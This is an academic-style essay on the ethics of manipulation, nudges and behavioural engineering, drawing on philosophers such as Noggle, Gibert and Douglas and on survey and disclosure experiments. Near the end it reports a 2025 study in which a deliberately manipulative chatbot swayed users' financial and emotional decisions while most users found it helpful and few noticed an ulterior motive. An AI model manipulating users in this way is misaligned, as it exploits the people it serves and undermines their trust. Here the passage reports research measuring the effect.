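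Riker saw nothing wrong with this. The club has no single preference for the chairperson to override, and he could not have set a neutral agenda, so Riker asked whether it wasn't odd to require a man to act against himself. Noggle finds this argument less convincing when Riker extends it to gerrymandering. There may be no single correct way to draw electoral districts, but it doesn't follow that a map excluding a group of voters is as legitimate as one that represents them in proportion to their numbers. And the aviation club's chairperson could have drawn the order of the votes by lot instead.

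Noggle points out that Smith and the chairperson do different things. Smith changes the situation so that the officer makes a different decision. The chairperson changes the result without changing anyone's mind about the planes, just as a gerrymander changes who wins without changing how anyone votes. Orchestration, as defined here, means getting people to act as one wants, so it covers what Smith does to the officer but not gerrymandering. In this respect it is narrower than Noggle's "situational manipulation", which covers both.

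### A threat to end a friendship

Irving's threat to end his friendship with Tonya if she does Y is harder to classify. It changes her situation, because she can no longer both do Y and keep her friend, but it also puts her under emotional pressure. Under Mills's criterion, the threat seems to count as a change to Tonya's situation, while Iago's planting of the handkerchief counts as a change to Othello's mind, even though he moves a physical object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as puzzling, because Irving interferes with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as Iago interferes with Othello's.

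One could instead ask whether the influence would still work if the person fully understood the situation. Iago's trick would fail if Othello knew how the handkerchief got there. Irving's threat can work on Tonya even if she understands it, just as Smith's plan worked on the admitting officer. By this test, the threat counts as situational, however directly it affects her feelings. But if it also makes Tonya panic and forget that she has other friends, part of its effect depends on her misjudging her situation.

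Irving's threat is better understood as orchestration that he announces in advance. It also looks a little like rational persuasion, since he tells Tonya something true that is a reason not to do Y, but he made it true himself. A mutual friend who warned her that Irving would end the friendship would be telling her about that consequence without imposing it.

### Healthy food at eye level

The usual example in the debate about nudges is a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level because customers are more likely to choose what they notice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge", and *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) quotes their condition that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". The cafeteria meets this condition because anyone who wants cake can take it from a lower shelf.

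The manager gives her customers no new reason to choose the salad, which costs and tastes the same on any shelf, whereas the officer got a new reason to admit Smith. Unlike the police, the customers also needn't believe anything false. The arrangement works by directing their attention. It is still orchestration, because the manager arranges people's surroundings instead of offering them considerations. So orchestration can change what people have reason to do, or only what they notice.

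Critics worry mainly about nudges that don't change people's reasons. Till Grüne-Yanoff calls such policies manipulative because governments use them to affect people's choices by deliberately exploiting biases instead of engaging people's reasoning. Noggle sees no serious concern about manipulation when a nudge gives people clearer information about a mortgage or helps them stick to their own commitment to save, but he does when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out, counting on their tendency to leave things as they are.

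Defenders reply that they endorse only nudges that help people get what they already want. Mark White objects that the person doing the nudging can't know each customer's interests. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen answer that nudges are weak, so people who don't want the healthy option will resist. That is plausible for someone who came in for cake, but less so for someone with only a slight preference for it. The nudge probably works best on people with weak preferences, and it is least clear that it helps those people get what they wanted.

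The philosopher Neil Levy (2012) defends arranging people's surroundings more generally. He argues that it is likely to be more effective than drugs or genetic modification at protecting people from their own cognitive and emotional limitations. He thinks it can also respect their autonomy if the interventions are carefully selected. Examples could include the cafeteria and a supermarket that keeps sweets away from the till.

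### The crowded train

Another defence of nudges is that some arrangement is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a doctor who reports both the survival rate and the death rate has to mention one of them first. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, conclude that in such cases "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". If customers will be influenced anyway, it seems strange to object when the cafeteria manager influences them for their own good.

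People can't escape all non-rational influence, but that doesn't by itself make it acceptable to influence them that way on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. A rival for the job is standing near the door, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the car just as the door closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people, but that doesn't excuse pushing his rival out on purpose.

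This reply answers the argument from unavoidability, but it doesn't show that the manager does anything wrong. Jones's shove is wrong largely because it harms his rival for Jones's own benefit. Suppose another passenger has to bump somebody and deliberately avoids a man with a broken arm. She also chooses whom to bump, but nobody would object. Whether the manager is more like this passenger or more like Jones depends on what the manager is trying to achieve and how the arrangement works.

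Thaler and Sunstein consider several other ways the manager could arrange the food, including at random, to maximise profit, to favour the suppliers who offer the largest bribes, and to try to reproduce what customers would choose on their own. The last may be impossible, because if the order always affects choices, there may be no fact about what customers would choose without it. Random placement is possible and avoids steering anyone towards a goal, but it would leave some customers eating worse for no good reason. The best argument for the healthy arrangement is therefore that it is better for customers than the alternatives, not that the manager had no choice.

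### What the manager would be willing to admit

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, draw the line between manipulation and acceptable influence differently. They think that someone who gives people reasons avoids manipulating them by meeting two conditions:

1. The influencer considers the reasons suitable support for the conclusion.
2. The influencer intends to provide true and relevant information, and doesn't hide information pertinent to his intentions.

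Arranging people's situation usually fails the second condition, because the arranger gives them no reasons. Dowding and Oprea therefore consider such influence generally manipulative, unless its purpose is evident or the arranger discloses it. On their view, the cafeteria manager manipulates her customers slightly if she doesn't put up a sign.

To judge how manipulative an arrangement is, Dowding and Oprea imagine that the arranger discloses her real reasons. They ask how embarrassed she would be to do so, and whether her customers would feel manipulated on hearing them. A cafeteria manager would say that she puts healthy food at eye level because people are more likely to choose it there and she wants to encourage healthy eating. A supermarket manager might have to say that the store sells the best shelf positions to the highest bidder.

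Embarrassment is an unreliable measure, since a shameless politician could announce a gerrymander proudly. The customers' reaction seems more informative, although they might resent a harmless arrangement or fail to see what is wrong with a harmful one. Experiments can also test whether people behave differently once they are told about a nudge.

I am less convinced that silence about an arrangement is enough to make it manipulative. The teacher who separates two talkative pupils without explaining why hasn't told them anything false or encouraged any misunderstanding. It seems natural to say that she doesn't manipulate them at all. Dowding and Oprea could say that she manipulates them only slightly and is justified in doing so. That description seems less natural, but it makes the practical disagreement small.

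### A route, a fault and a practice

If the teacher isn't manipulating her pupils, orchestration and manipulation must be different kinds of category. Orchestration is a way of influencing people, while manipulation is a fault in the influence. The table below is this report's own synthesis. It uses "persuasion" for any attempt to influence people by offering them considerations, even bad ones, so the term is broader than "rational persuasion", which excludes misleading arguments.

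| Route | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | An honest argument | A misleading argument |
| Orchestration | A speed bump | A cancellation process built to exhaust people |

An argument can mislead people without containing anything false. In one of Sunstein's examples, a real estate company gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly price and ignore the very high cost of electricity, water, repairs and upkeep. It could do this with accurate figures.

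The speed bump and the cancellation process are harder to tell apart, because both discourage people from doing something by making it unpleasant. But drivers can see the bump and know what it is for, and it gives them a real reason to slow down. It isn't a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, since drivers on that road can't easily avoid it. The cancellation process is what Sunstein calls "sludge", a deliberate effort to make something harder than necessary so that people won't do it. Customers may not know how many pages are left, and may give up in frustration even though they still want to cancel.

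Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulators can wear down people's resistance to temptation until those people form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. He explains this with ego depletion, the doubtful theory of willpower that Frischmann and Selinger also relied on. But ordinary impatience would be enough to make the cancellation process work.

Suppose, however, that the company says at the start that cancelling takes forty minutes, and a customer correctly decides that cancelling a small subscription isn't worth the trouble. The company hasn't tricked her, and she hasn't made a mistake. This is clearly manipulation only on an account based on pressure, and a defender of that account would have to explain why a library fine isn't manipulation too. The company still treats her badly by requiring forty minutes for something she is entitled to do. The example in the table is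 therefore the clearest case of manipulation when the company hides how long the process takes or exploits people's impatience. Even then, Mills would presumably not call it manipulation if all it did was make leaving harder, but she could still use the table with "faulty" in place of "manipulative".

Behavioural engineering is an organised practice that can use either route, with or without the fault, so it doesn't have a cell of its own. The health service that tests six truthful letters engineers behaviour through honest persuasion. A real estate company could test which omissions fill its flats fastest. A council could try different spacings of speed bumps and keep the one that slows traffic most. The online newspaper's tool produced its nine-click page in much the same way. Hypernudges and Zuboff's herding both use orchestration, but herding removes alternatives while a hypernudge leaves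 them open.

People can also do any of these things once, without measuring anything. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk makes the related point that we can know an influence is not accidental without knowing what type it is.

### Whether the three can be kept apart

The two routes often overlap. According to Noggle, Levy has since argued that nudges are best seen as recommendations. A new employee may well stay in the default pension because she thinks her employer chose it for its quality. The default then gives her a consideration, as advice would. Her colleague may stay enrolled because he never opened the letter. We could tell the two cases apart by asking what each employee would do if they learned that the employer had picked the default by tossing a coin. She might reconsider, while he would probably do nothing. The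 same default can therefore persuade one person and orchestrate another, so the table has to classify each influence on a person rather than the device that produces it.

It is also debatable whether manipulation is always a fault. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Allen Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler through skilful manipulation instead of having security remove him. We might praise the politician, though one can reply that the manipulation was still somewhat wrong and merely better than force. That reply is harder to make about an artist who manipulates an audience's feelings, since the audience may have come for that. If one defines manipulation first and judges it afterwards, as Sunstein does, calling an act manipulative identifies a feature that usually counts against it, but does not settle whether anyone should do it.

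Behavioural engineering is easy to distinguish from persuasion and manipulation in principle. But a system that keeps whatever works, like the shoe seller's, can move from one cell to another overnight, so checking it once shows little about what it will do later.

Looking at influences one at a time could also miss their combined effect. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith worried in 1958 that advertising as a whole makes people favour private consumption over public goods, even if no single advertisement does so. Noggle suggests that surroundings full of nudges might similarly change people's underlying preferences, even if no single nudge does. This is only a possibility, but if it happened, each nudge, such as the salad at eye level, might still look harmless by itself.

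## Arguments about why manipulation is wrong

Someone who decides that putting the salad at eye level is manipulative still has to decide how much that matters. Philosophers disagree about how strongly manipulation counts against an act, and about why it does. The second question matters for behavioural engineering because some explanations of why manipulation is wrong apply only to influence that damages people's reasoning, and much behavioural engineering does not affect their reasoning.

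### The interrogator and the bomb

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a new version of the Irving and Tonya example to test views about how wrong manipulation is. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, Irving should have let the bomb go off. Kant notoriously held this view about lying, but few philosophers want to extend it to manipulation.

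Two milder views allow Irving to manipulate Tonya. If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, he had a moral reason not to, but the lives he saved outweighed it. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, circumstances can cancel the presumption, and he may have done nothing wrong at all. The difference matters if Irving could also have got the location by reasoning with her. On the first view he should have reasoned with her, while on the second he had no moral reason to prefer doing so.

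Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two views. An actor who plays on the audience's emotions does nothing wrong, and neither does a footballer who tricks a defender into going the wrong way, because the setting cancels the presumption that manipulation is wrong. Where nothing cancels it, manipulation is wrong to some extent but may still be justified. This seems the most plausible of these views because it doesn't treat the footballer's trick as even slightly wrong.

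One possible test of whether manipulation wronged someone is what the manipulator owes them afterwards. The philosopher Sophie Gibert describes a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. The negotiator owes him no apology, and Gibert takes this as a sign that manipulating him wasn't even slightly wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally a serious wrong. The hostage taker forfeited his right to object when he took hostages. Parmer seems correct, so we can learn little about manipulation in general from the missing apology. If Tonya likewise forfeited her right to object by planting a bomb, then Irving didn't wrong her.

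Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He writes that it is "not even typically bad", and that it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are. In his sense, a host manipulates a guest if he uses non-rational influence to calm her insecurities so that she can enjoy the party. He thinks social life depends on a great deal of this. The dispute is partly about words, since Cohen counts many more influences as manipulation than most people do. The working definition used here covers only influence that people usually consider faulty. This builds in something like the presumption, so using the definition as evidence against him would be circular. But Cohen can agree that some manipulation is wrong, and then he also needs to explain why.

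### Harm, and manipulation that helps

Noggle pointed out in his 1996 paper that if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives people, something else must be wrong with manipulation that deceives nobody. Harm is an obvious candidate, because both tricks and pressure can harm people. Manipulation can keep someone in an abusive relationship or get them to sign an exploitative contract. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, suggests that harm is so common because people usually turn to manipulation when they expect other methods to fail. Those methods often fail because the target is reasonable and what the manipulator wants is bad for her.

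Gorin also describes a case in which manipulation helps. Mildred has dementia and appears to have an infection, but her son Nathaniel can't persuade her to go to the hospital. She would go if his father, who died years ago, told her to. Mildred often mistakes Nathaniel for his father, so he waits until she does, plays along and asks her to go. She agrees. Nathaniel may well have done the right thing, but it would have been better if he could have convinced her with the real reasons, and harm can't explain why. Similarly, showing that customers eat better doesn't settle whether the cafeteria manager was entitled to manipulate them. Few philosophers, if any, claim that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does, though harm plausibly makes it worse.

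*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a more careful argument from welfare, alongside a Kantian argument about agency and dignity. Manipulators replace people's choices with their own, and outsiders usually know less about a person's life than she does. Even a well-meaning manipulator is therefore likely to choose badly for her. This is a good reason to distrust well-meaning manipulators in general, but it doesn't apply to Nathaniel, who understands the infection better than Mildred does.

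The argument from welfare also has an odd consequence for companies that collect data. Suppose a company has ten years of a woman's sleep and spending records and knows some things about her that she doesn't. The argument implies that manipulating her for her own good becomes less objectionable as the company learns more, but many people would find it more disturbing. A defender could reply that companies rarely use such knowledge purely for the customer's benefit. That is probably true, but it gives no reason to object to a company that does.

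### Autonomy, and people who still choose for themselves

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. People can't reflect on an influence they don't notice. Joseph Raz's view that manipulation perverts the way people reach decisions supports a similar objection, which also covers influence that people do notice.

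However, manipulation can support someone's autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner. A month later she is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He has helped her carry out her own decision, yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation. One reply is that Irving reduced her autonomy for an evening but increased it over the following years, which would explain why his act was both regrettable and justified. But people who think it wrong to undermine a person's autonomy, even to give her more of it later, can't give this reply.

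Sarah Buss raised a more general objection in 2005. She argued that our obligation not to manipulate or deceive one another "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". First, she argued that manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually depend on it, because they want the victim to make a particular choice. Second, she argued that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. A man courting a woman might hide his nervousness and wait a day before answering her messages, and she might be sorry if nobody ever took such trouble over her.

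Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer the first argument by counting the ability to achieve one's own ends as part of autonomy. If Irving lies to Tonya about which train goes to Boston, she still chooses a train according to her own values, but she ends up in the wrong city. Buss herself writes, in a passage Gorin quotes, that manipulation can prevent someone from "governing herself with an accurate understanding of her situation". The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call this a loss of autonomy.

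Buss's second argument works best for practices that people understand and can leave. The woman being courted roughly knows what her suitor is doing, may be doing the same to him, and can stop seeing him. A subscriber five clicks into a nine-click cancellation process hasn't agreed to anything comparable. So autonomous people would accept some manipulation, and defenders of the autonomy explanation can deny that manipulation is wrong when people understand it and can leave. They would then have to explain how other manipulation differs without just repeating that people wouldn't accept it.

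### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills instead objects that manipulators treat people as things. She says a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. This describes the shoe seller's system well. It also recalls Kant's principle that we should respect people as rational agents and never use them merely as means. But Kant's idea of rational agency was very intellectual, and following it strictly might rule out all appeals to emotion. Asking a bully to imagine being bullied would then be disrespectful, which is hard to believe.

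The comparison with things also fits badly with Buss's point that manipulators rely on their victims to choose. Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from that point. In his view, the victim's agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Jones, the sceptical politician who quotes Scripture, thus uses as a means his voters' ability to reason, which Kant thought we must respect.

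An obvious objection is that Irving serves Tonya's ends rather than his own when he manipulates her into staying away from her partner. Renzo replies that a well-meaning manipulator still imposes an end, namely that the other person achieve her goal, and doesn't treat her as free to decide whether to pursue it. This reply is less convincing than the rest of his account, because a friend who gave Tonya honest arguments for staying away would have the same end, and nobody would say that the friend imposed it on her. The difference must therefore lie in Irving's method, which gets Tonya to respond badly to her reasons. Renzo could accept this, since it is part of his definition of manipulation, but then the idea of using someone as a means explains less than it first seemed to.

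His account may explain why tricking Mildred seems less wrong than tricking a healthy parent would. Her dementia has left her with little ability to respond to reasons for going to the hospital, so Nathaniel has little of that ability to exploit.

### Whether mistakes are bad enough

Noggle has recently argued that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad. An advantage of this view is that it needs no special theory of what is bad about being manipulated, since we already think it is bad for people to believe falsehoods or act against their own judgment.

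Cohen doubts that the badness of mistakes can explain why manipulation wrongs its victim. Someone who overpays a bill by £20 has made a mistake whether she misread it or a waiter tricked her. But she has a complaint against someone only if she was tricked, and she may then feel violated as well as poorer. Noggle could reply by comparing mistakes to injuries. A broken arm is equally bad whether it results from a fall or an attack, but only the attacker has wronged anyone. If mistakes are similar, their badness explains why we shouldn't cause them, and the manipulator's responsibility for the mistake explains the victim's complaint.

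This comparison works less well when the mistake does no damage. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* imagines that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Iago's scheming then leaves Othello with a true belief, but Othello could still complain about how he came to have it. Noggle could say that the mistake was in the reasoning, because Othello gave a handkerchief far more weight than it deserved. But it isn't obvious that a bad inference with a true conclusion is bad enough to explain his complaint. Tonya's case is harder still to explain this way, because if Irving gets her to stay away by exaggerating the danger, her mistake may benefit her greatly.

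### Gibert's reduction to other rights

All the explanations so far try to find something wrong with manipulation itself. In her summary of her 2023 paper, in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), Gibert rejects the standard view that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to people's reasoning. She thinks it is wrong only when, and only because, it infringes some other right against interference.

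Gibert's argument rests on cases in which someone makes another person reason worse and seems to do nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before sweaters and ties, because the suits' high prices will make him willing to pay more for the rest. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, hoping he will try something reckless. Gibert also contrasts flattering a man's ego during a negotiation, which she thinks is permissible, with bringing up sensitive information to make him too ashamed to negotiate well. Both make his reasoning worse, so she thinks the second must be wrong for some other reason.

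Parmer questions whether these cases are as innocent as they look. Rugby referees can penalise players for faking an injury, and American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. People also criticise trash talk as unsporting, which sounds like a moral criticism. Even if the tactics are permissible, manipulation could still be wrong by default. Knocking people out is wrong by default too, but boxers are allowed to do it because they have agreed to box. Players and negotiators might similarly give up their right not to be manipulated.

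Gibert had anticipated this and objected that people who gave up that right would have to put up with any manipulation, including the use of shameful secrets. Parmer answers that letting someone into your house doesn't give them permission to smash the furniture. The negotiator can still complain that his opponent has invaded his privacy, though not that he has been manipulated.

Parmer's comparison with boxing is weakest for the customer. He may have come in for a tie and never thought of shopping as a contest, so it is hard to say when he gave up a right. Perhaps the saleswoman wrongs him very slightly, or perhaps Gibert is right and she doesn't wrong him at all. Intuitions about such a small matter are probably too weak to decide between the two theories.

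Gibert has more trouble with manipulation that seems wrong but violates no familiar right. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, since Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have and is arguing against a right not to be manipulated. He also thinks she must explain why people so often complain of manipulation if the manipulation itself is never what was wrong. She could say that "you manipulated me" is a rough way of referring to some more specific wrong, as "you cheated me" can refer to a forged signature or a false weight. That seems possible, but she would still need to say which wrongs these are.

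### Douglas on trespassing on the mind

Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, proposes a right that could fill part of this gap. He argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, just as they have one against interference with their bodies. In *New Book*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about his argument, he gives two examples of trespass on the body: a doctor who injects a patient with a vaccine without her consent, and a stranger who strokes the back of someone's neck on a packed train. He suggests that a game designer can similarly trespass on the mind by using loot boxes (packages of random prizes) to make someone want to keep playing.

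Douglas argues for this right on the grounds that it best explains why influences in a series of such cases seem wrong. Douglas's second argument is that people own themselves, and therefore their minds. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) offers a third argument, which readers who reject self-ownership might prefer. If the law protects the body against significant interference without consent, consistency is a reason for it to protect the mind too.

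The right against mental interference covers some actions that significantly change a person's mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. The clearest violations work directly on the brain, but subliminal images and some conditioning can also count. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) presents mental interference as a further category alongside persuasion, coercion and manipulation. It only partly overlaps with manipulation. Secretly giving Janice ecstasy would interfere with her mind, although Barnhill wouldn't call it manipulation. James manipulates Jacques with powerful arguments against God's existence, but Jacques responds to them as reasons, so James probably doesn't interfere with his mind in Douglas's sense.

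According to a project report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the main objection to such a right is that ordinary influences, including some standard marketing, would violate it. For example, the smell of cookies makes people want cookies without giving them an argument. Douglas can reply that the right covers only significant changes, and that the smell of cookies doesn't change anyone much. But the effect of a single loot box may also be small. If loot boxes violate the right, it is presumably because hundreds of them together produce a strong desire to play, so one would have to judge the whole series of rewards. Someone who made hundreds of small changes to another person's surroundings might then also violate the right, if those changes influenced the person without giving them an argument.

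### Arranging what people reason about

Many arrangements don't work that way, because people respond to them by reasoning well. Gorin quotes Carol Rovane's example of a prank. You always take your umbrella when your housemates take theirs, so a prankster removes all the umbrellas but yours from the stand by the door. You infer that your housemates expect rain, and you take your umbrella. The prankster changed your evidence but didn't interfere with your reasoning, so the prank probably isn't mental interference. On the mistake explanation, it is bad because you now believe something false about your housemates. On the harm explanation, there is almost nothing wrong with it.

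The explanations differ more when the arranger changes the options themselves and tells people the truth about them. Suppose a warehouse company that needs night workers releases its day shifts only after the night shifts are full, and tells workers so. It tries different release times on different groups of workers and keeps whichever schedule fills the nights at the lowest pay. Ana needs work this week. She reads the list, thinks it over and takes a night shift because it is the best option available to her. The company has used behavioural engineering to fill the shift without causing any error in her reasoning.

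If manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, we have no objection to what the company did, because Ana didn't make a mistake. Nor did the company infringe the right Douglas describes, because her decision was sensitive to reasons and she would have refused the night shift if she had found something better. On the harm explanation, whether the company wronged her depends on whether working nights left her worse off than what she would otherwise have done. For Gibert, it depends on whether the company infringed one of her rights. It did if her contract promised equal access to day shifts, but breach of contract is already a familiar kind of wrong.

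Whether the autonomy explanation applies to Ana's case depends on what autonomy is. Gorin discusses John Christman's account, on which a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it, provided that nothing inhibited her reflection. Gorin points out that giving people a limited set of options, or presenting them in a certain order, doesn't inhibit reflection, so Ana seems autonomous on this account. But if autonomy includes the ability to achieve one's own ends, as the reply to Buss requires, the company has reduced Ana's autonomy by holding back the day shifts. She would be just as badly off if the company had no day shifts to offer, so one would also have to explain why withholding them is worse.

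Mills's complaint about levers fits the company's conduct best, though she wouldn't call that conduct manipulation. The company gives Ana real reasons to work nights, but it created those reasons for their effect on her and chose them by experiment. Renzo's view fits only in part. The company uses Ana's good judgment to fill its shifts, but she doesn't respond badly to her reasons, so by his definition it hasn't manipulated her.

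Physical surroundings raise the same issue without any experiments. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* discusses Langdon Winner's account of underpasses that were deliberately built low and kept certain classes of people from reaching places of recreation. Historians dispute the story, but if it is true, those people may have reasoned correctly that they couldn't get there. On Klenk's proposal, their behaviour could still count as manipulated because an injustice explains it. Gibert could instead describe the wrong as discrimination, without appealing to manipulation.

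Whether behavioural engineering looks like a new wrong therefore depends partly on which explanation one accepts. If the wrong lies in causing mistakes or interfering with minds, engineering is wrong only when it includes tricks, weakness of will or crude conditioning, and measuring and adjusting only make these more effective. If the wrong lies in treating reasons as levers, measuring and adjusting matter in themselves, because the company uses them to find out which levers work. There may also be wrongs that no single worker's complaint captures. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think that structural objections to influence by AI are stronger than objections about how it treats individuals.

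Ordinary wages are a problem for the view about levers. An employer who raises night pay until enough people volunteer is also creating reasons for the sake of their effect, and may also find the right rate by trial and error, but few people would think this wrongs anyone. A defender could say that higher pay gives Ana something, while holding back the day shifts takes something away. But that depends on whether she was entitled to the day shifts, which is the same problem about baselines that makes it hard to tell threats from offers.

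## Surveys and disclosure experiments on hidden influence

The warehouse company told its workers how it released the shifts, and the night shifts still filled. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, so by their definition the company didn't manipulate Ana. Part of the definition's appeal comes from the common beliefs that people object to being influenced without noticing and that such influence stops working once they know about it. Researchers have tested both beliefs, mostly with nudges.

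### Attitudes to overt and covert nudges

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, surveyed 2,775 people in the United States and Canada. Each person read about one programme meant to improve decisions about eating, shopping, exercise, investing or work, either through conscious thought or subconsciously. They rated how much it would attract them to a company that offered it. In the eating scenario, an employer's cafeteria either displayed the nutritional content of all its food or moved sweets and crisps somewhere less convenient.

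Respondents mildly preferred the conscious version in every scenario except work. In the eating scenario, the labels averaged 6.81 on a nine-point scale and the moved sweets 6.33. Both ratings are above the midpoint, so even people who read about the covert programme leaned towards the employer that used it.

The main analysis also left out everyone whose view of the programme didn't match its description. That removed half of the people who read about a subconscious influence, because they thought it was mostly conscious, but only 17 per cent of the others. The remaining groups may not be comparable, since people who see moved sweets as a subconscious influence may already be more suspicious. When Felsen and colleagues included everyone, the preference remained for shopping, exercise and investing but was no longer statistically significant for eating. The disagreement is also awkward for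 the hidden-influence definition. If so many readers reject an explicit statement that an influence is subconscious, people will probably find it harder to agree on whether an influence is hidden in real cases.

A more basic problem is that the two cafeterias differ in more than openness, because labels give customers information about the food and moving the sweets doesn't. In *Transparency and nudging*, a review of this research, Michaelsen (2024) makes the same criticism of surveys in general. In one of his examples, Jung and Mellers found more support for telling employees about the benefits of a medical plan than for enrolling them by default. Respondents may like being given reasons. If so, the results support the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning at least as much as they support the view that it is hidden.

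A cleaner test compares the same nudge with and without a notice disclosing it. In several studies that Michaelsen reviews, people made actual choices under these conditions, and the notice made no difference to how autonomous or satisfied they felt.

### Who is influencing whom, and for what

People's answers also depend on the aim of a nudge and on who is behind it. In *American attitudes toward nudges* (2016), Jung and Mellers discuss earlier research in which partisan differences disappeared when nudges were described without a policy goal or policymaker. In *Do Europeans like nudges?* (2016), Reisch and Sunstein cite findings that people approve more of nudges towards healthy behaviour when the source is an expert and seems well-intentioned.

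Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, ran online experiments in three countries. Most participants accepted mild steering by the government, but a substantial share would have preferred that it only provide information. Some refused the option the government promoted, although they would otherwise have chosen it. Someone who rejects a covert nudge in a survey may therefore be objecting to the government rather than to the covertness.

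Even a perfect survey would show only whether people accept a practice, not whether it is wrong. The contented slaves Skinner worried about would presumably approve of the system that controlled them. Surveys are better evidence about what counts as manipulation, because "manipulation" is an ordinary word and a definition that conflicts with how most people use it needs a good justification.

### Manipulation and free choice

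For *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, the psychologist Magda Osman and her colleagues asked 961 people from 46 countries to describe a time when they suspected they had been manipulated without being aware of it. Marketing accounted for 45 per cent of the examples and politics for 3 per cent.

Osman and Bechlivanidis followed this up in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* (2021), with three studies of 222, 377 and 283 people. Participants rated how much manipulation various situations involved, and how much free choice and conscious control people kept. Participants who judged situations in general suspected manipulation most in research and therapy, while those who judged their own experiences suspected it most in the media and marketing. Age, gender, education, politics and religion made little difference.

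Whether people think hidden manipulation takes away free choice depends on the situation. In Medical Xpress (2023), Osman describes eight studies, with 1,230 participants in total, that often found no reliable link between high ratings of manipulation and low ratings of free choice. *What are the critical factors that matter to our free choice* (2025) reports a stronger link for microtargeting, subliminal advertising and hypnosis than for jingles, product placement and political campaigning. The link was also stronger when people imagined themselves as the target. These results fit Buss's point that manipulators usually leave their victims able to choose, although people seem less sure of this when they are the victims.

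The studies can't show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden, because the researchers asked only about manipulation outside awareness. People also can't reliably report influence they may not have noticed. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* reports that consumers with a strong need to make sense of events see persuasion even where there is none.

People often seem not to notice when an AI manipulates them. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial or emotional problems with a chatbot. Among those given a manipulative chatbot, 76 to 87 per cent found it helpful, depending on the topic and the version, and only 8 to 29 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. More may have been suspicious, since the researchers hadn't asked about motives. Still, a survey asking users whether AI had manipulated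 them would probably miss many cases.

### Telling people about a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults, which take effect unless people choose something else, "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested this with alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times. The article gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form for recording which treatments someone would want if they were dying and too ill to decide.

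The form had an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis. Some forms favoured prolonging life and others favoured comfort. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. As part of the explanation, participants learned that others had the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked answers as medical advice.

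The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| When participants learned about the default | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| After choosing, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without eliminating it, but among people who were warned in advance, the gap was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments. The default had no effect on answers to a broader question about whether they would rather live as long as possible or be comfortable. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever form they had, which suggests that defaults matter less when people already have firm views.

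It isn't clear why the gap persisted on the blank form. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the choice, or that people may have wanted to be consistent or to avoid the effort of reconsidering. The choice was also hypothetical, and people might think harder about a real directive.

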